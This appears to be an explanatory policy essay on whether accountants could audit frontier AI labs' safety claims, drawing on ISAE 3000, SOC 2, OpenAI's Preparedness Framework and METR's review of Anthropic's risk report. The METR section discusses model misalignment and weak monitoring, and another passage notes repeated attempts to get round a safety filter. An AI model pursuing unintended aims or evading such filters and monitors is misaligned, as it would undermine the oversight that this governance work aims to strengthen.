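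The UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, was working on best practice in October 2026. It tests frontier models by agreement with the labs and cannot block a release. Professional bodies have no reserved seats there. They have a better chance of influence through another of the department's programmes, under which it published a plan in 2025 for a group including professional bodies to write a code of ethics for people who assess AI systems.

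### How an assurance engagement works

Accountants check many non-financial claims, such as a factory's reported carbon emissions. The main international standard for this work is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board last thoroughly revised in 2013. American accountants have their own similar standards.

An engagement needs a claim and criteria for judging it. The criteria must be relevant, complete, neutral and understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would reach similar conclusions from the same facts. The criteria must also be available to the report's readers. If the criteria fail these tests, the practitioner should turn the job down.

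The White House's plan for vetting models would be hard to use in a public audit. Fortune (2026) reported in August that officials would share the plan only with companies that might take part. An auditor could report privately to those companies, but other readers would not know what a model had to do to pass.

Once the criteria are clear, the practitioner works out where the claim is most likely to be wrong and gathers evidence, for example by inspecting records, repeating a procedure or interviewing staff. A manager's assurance that a test took place is weaker evidence than the computer's log of the test.

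How much work the practitioner must do depends on the level of assurance. "Reasonable" assurance requires enough evidence for a positive opinion, for example that a company followed its policy in all material respects. "Limited" assurance takes less work, and the practitioner reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim was wrong. If the claim turns out to be seriously wrong, the practitioner must say so. If the company withholds important evidence, the practitioner must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

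The practitioner must be independent of the company, which rules out owning its shares or checking their own earlier work. The practitioner's firm must have a quality control system, and professional bodies and regulators can punish accountants who break the rules. ISAE 3000 does not reserve the work for accountants, but anyone else who claims to follow it must meet ethical and quality requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants.

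OpenAI and Anthropic already pay accounting firms for something similar, the SOC 2 report, which contains the firm's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as data security. Business customers often ask for these reports before they buy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria, and only licensed accounting firms can issue the reports.

Customer demand has therefore brought an accountancy body's standard into frontier labs' security practices. But a company chooses which systems its SOC 2 report covers, so a report on how OpenAI protects business customers' data need not cover how it protects model weights.

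### Auditing one rule in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the release of a model that reaches the High threshold only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Suppose OpenAI claimed to have followed this rule for a new model that reached the High threshold in biology, and hired an accounting firm to check the claim.

The firm could confirm the order of events by comparing engineers' records of when they switched on the safeguards with release logs of when customers first got the model. The firm would also have to check that customers received the version the testers had examined, since a lab may keep training a model after the first tests.

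The firm could also check that the safeguards were running. If OpenAI claimed that a filter screened every request, the firm could draw 1,000 requests at random from the logs. If all 1,000 had been screened, the firm could be 95% confident that the filter had skipped no more than about 0.3% of requests. But a filter can screen a request and still wrongly let it through, so the firm would need to test the filter's accuracy separately.

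The High rating would be harder to audit. Accountants could check that staff had run the tests in the framework and recorded the scores correctly. But a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities, and experts have not agreed on how much effort is enough. This matters most when a lab rates a model just below High, because the rule does not apply to that model.

Nobody could audit "sufficiently minimize" today, because the rule sets no maximum probability of severe harm. One competent, honest expert might accept a filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests, while another might insist on 99.9%.

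OpenAI could replace the phrase with a number, such as blocking 99% of the requests in a secret test written by outside biologists. An accountant could check that easily, but meeting the rule might not be enough for safety. If each attempt to get round the filter had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. OpenAI would also need a rule about how quickly it bans users who keep trying.

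For now, the firm could sign a statement that OpenAI had run the listed tests on the right version of the model and switched on its safeguards before release. The yearly outside check on Anthropic's procedures has a similar scope.

The same problem affects proposals for compulsory audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depend on prerequisites that the company had not spelled out. An effort called Appia aims to make labs' safety practices compatible across organisations and countries, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

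### METR's review of Anthropic

METR is not part of a licensed profession, but it has judged a lab's conclusion as well as its procedures. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

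METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An accountant would have struggled to publish such a review, because under ISAE 3000 a practitioner with so little evidence would probably have had to decline to give an opinion on whether the risk was low. Readers would have learned that the evidence was insufficient, but not METR's best guess or the reasons for it. A review of this kind is more useful than a formal opinion while the science is unsettled.

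The disadvantage is that two reviewers could read the same documents and disagree, with no agreed criteria for deciding who is right. METR also depends on what a lab chooses to show it. An accountant with a secretive client faces the same problem, but has a professional duty to report when missing evidence prevents a clean opinion.

No professional body could discipline METR's staff for careless work, and METR's independence rests on its own policies. If Barnes became scientific adviser to the labs' standards authority while still running METR, she would be helping to write standards for an organisation the labs had founded while her staff reviewed those labs. An accountancy firm's ethics code would require it to deal with that conflict.

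### Should accountants audit the labs?

Accountancy bodies have long wanted companies to get more of their claims checked. Accountancy Europe (2022), which represents national accountancy institutes, proposed that companies publicly state whether their controls over financial reporting work, and said an auditor's opinion would make the statement more reliable. The labs could do the same for their safety controls.

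Accountants' experience would help most where a failure leaves written records. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing. An auditor who read the emails and interviewed the staff could have discovered this without knowing much about machine learning. Large accounting firms can also send teams to several countries and repeat the work every year, which would be difficult for a small non-profit.

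The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly independent audits of how they meet their duties, including managing risks such as disinformation. Large accounting firms carried out many of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. But the law does not reserve the work for accountants, and the social network X hired a consulting firm instead.

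Auditors have a mixed record even in financial auditing. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before €1.9 billion of its cash turned out not to exist. For part of that time, EY relied on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. An auditor who accepted a lab's summary of its test results without looking at the raw data would make a similar mistake. In 2024 the American audit regulator found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it inspected, though many of the inspected audits were by smaller firms.

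Auditors also have a financial reason to please the companies that pay them. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. The large audit firms now have commercial ties to the labs. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's products, and Deloitte said in 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 staff. Such ties could disqualify a firm from auditing the lab it works with.

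Few accountants could judge whether a biological-weapons test was good enough. Trump made a similar point about outside inspection in general, telling reporters that frontier models were "very complex". ISAE 3000 lets practitioners use outside experts, and accountants who check carbon emissions often work with engineers. But the accountant still has to understand the expert's work well enough to take responsibility for the opinion. A lab's customers might also take a clean opinion on its procedures as proof that its models are safe.

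It would probably be best to divide the work between accountants, who could check records, access controls and whether labs kept their promises, and technical evaluators such as METR, who could judge how dangerous the models were. Each group would publish its own conclusion, so that a good audit of a lab's records could not obscure a finding that its model posed a biological risk.

The history of accountancy is a reason not to let the labs decide who qualifies to audit them. Until 2002, American accountants wrote the auditing standards for listed companies. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave that power to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and allowed only two of its five members to be accountants. An authority that let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the qualifications for their own auditors would have a worse conflict of interest than the system Congress replaced.

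An accountancy institute can write rules for auditors, but it cannot make a lab hire one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants federal law to do that, and its blueprint proposes minimum federal standards for labs' safety frameworks and independent assurance that labs meet them. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 2026, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI and has "Independent Evaluation" in its full name. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Accountancy bodies could then ask for a clause that holds every lab's auditor, accountant or not, to rules on evidence and independence at least as strict as those in ISAE 3000.
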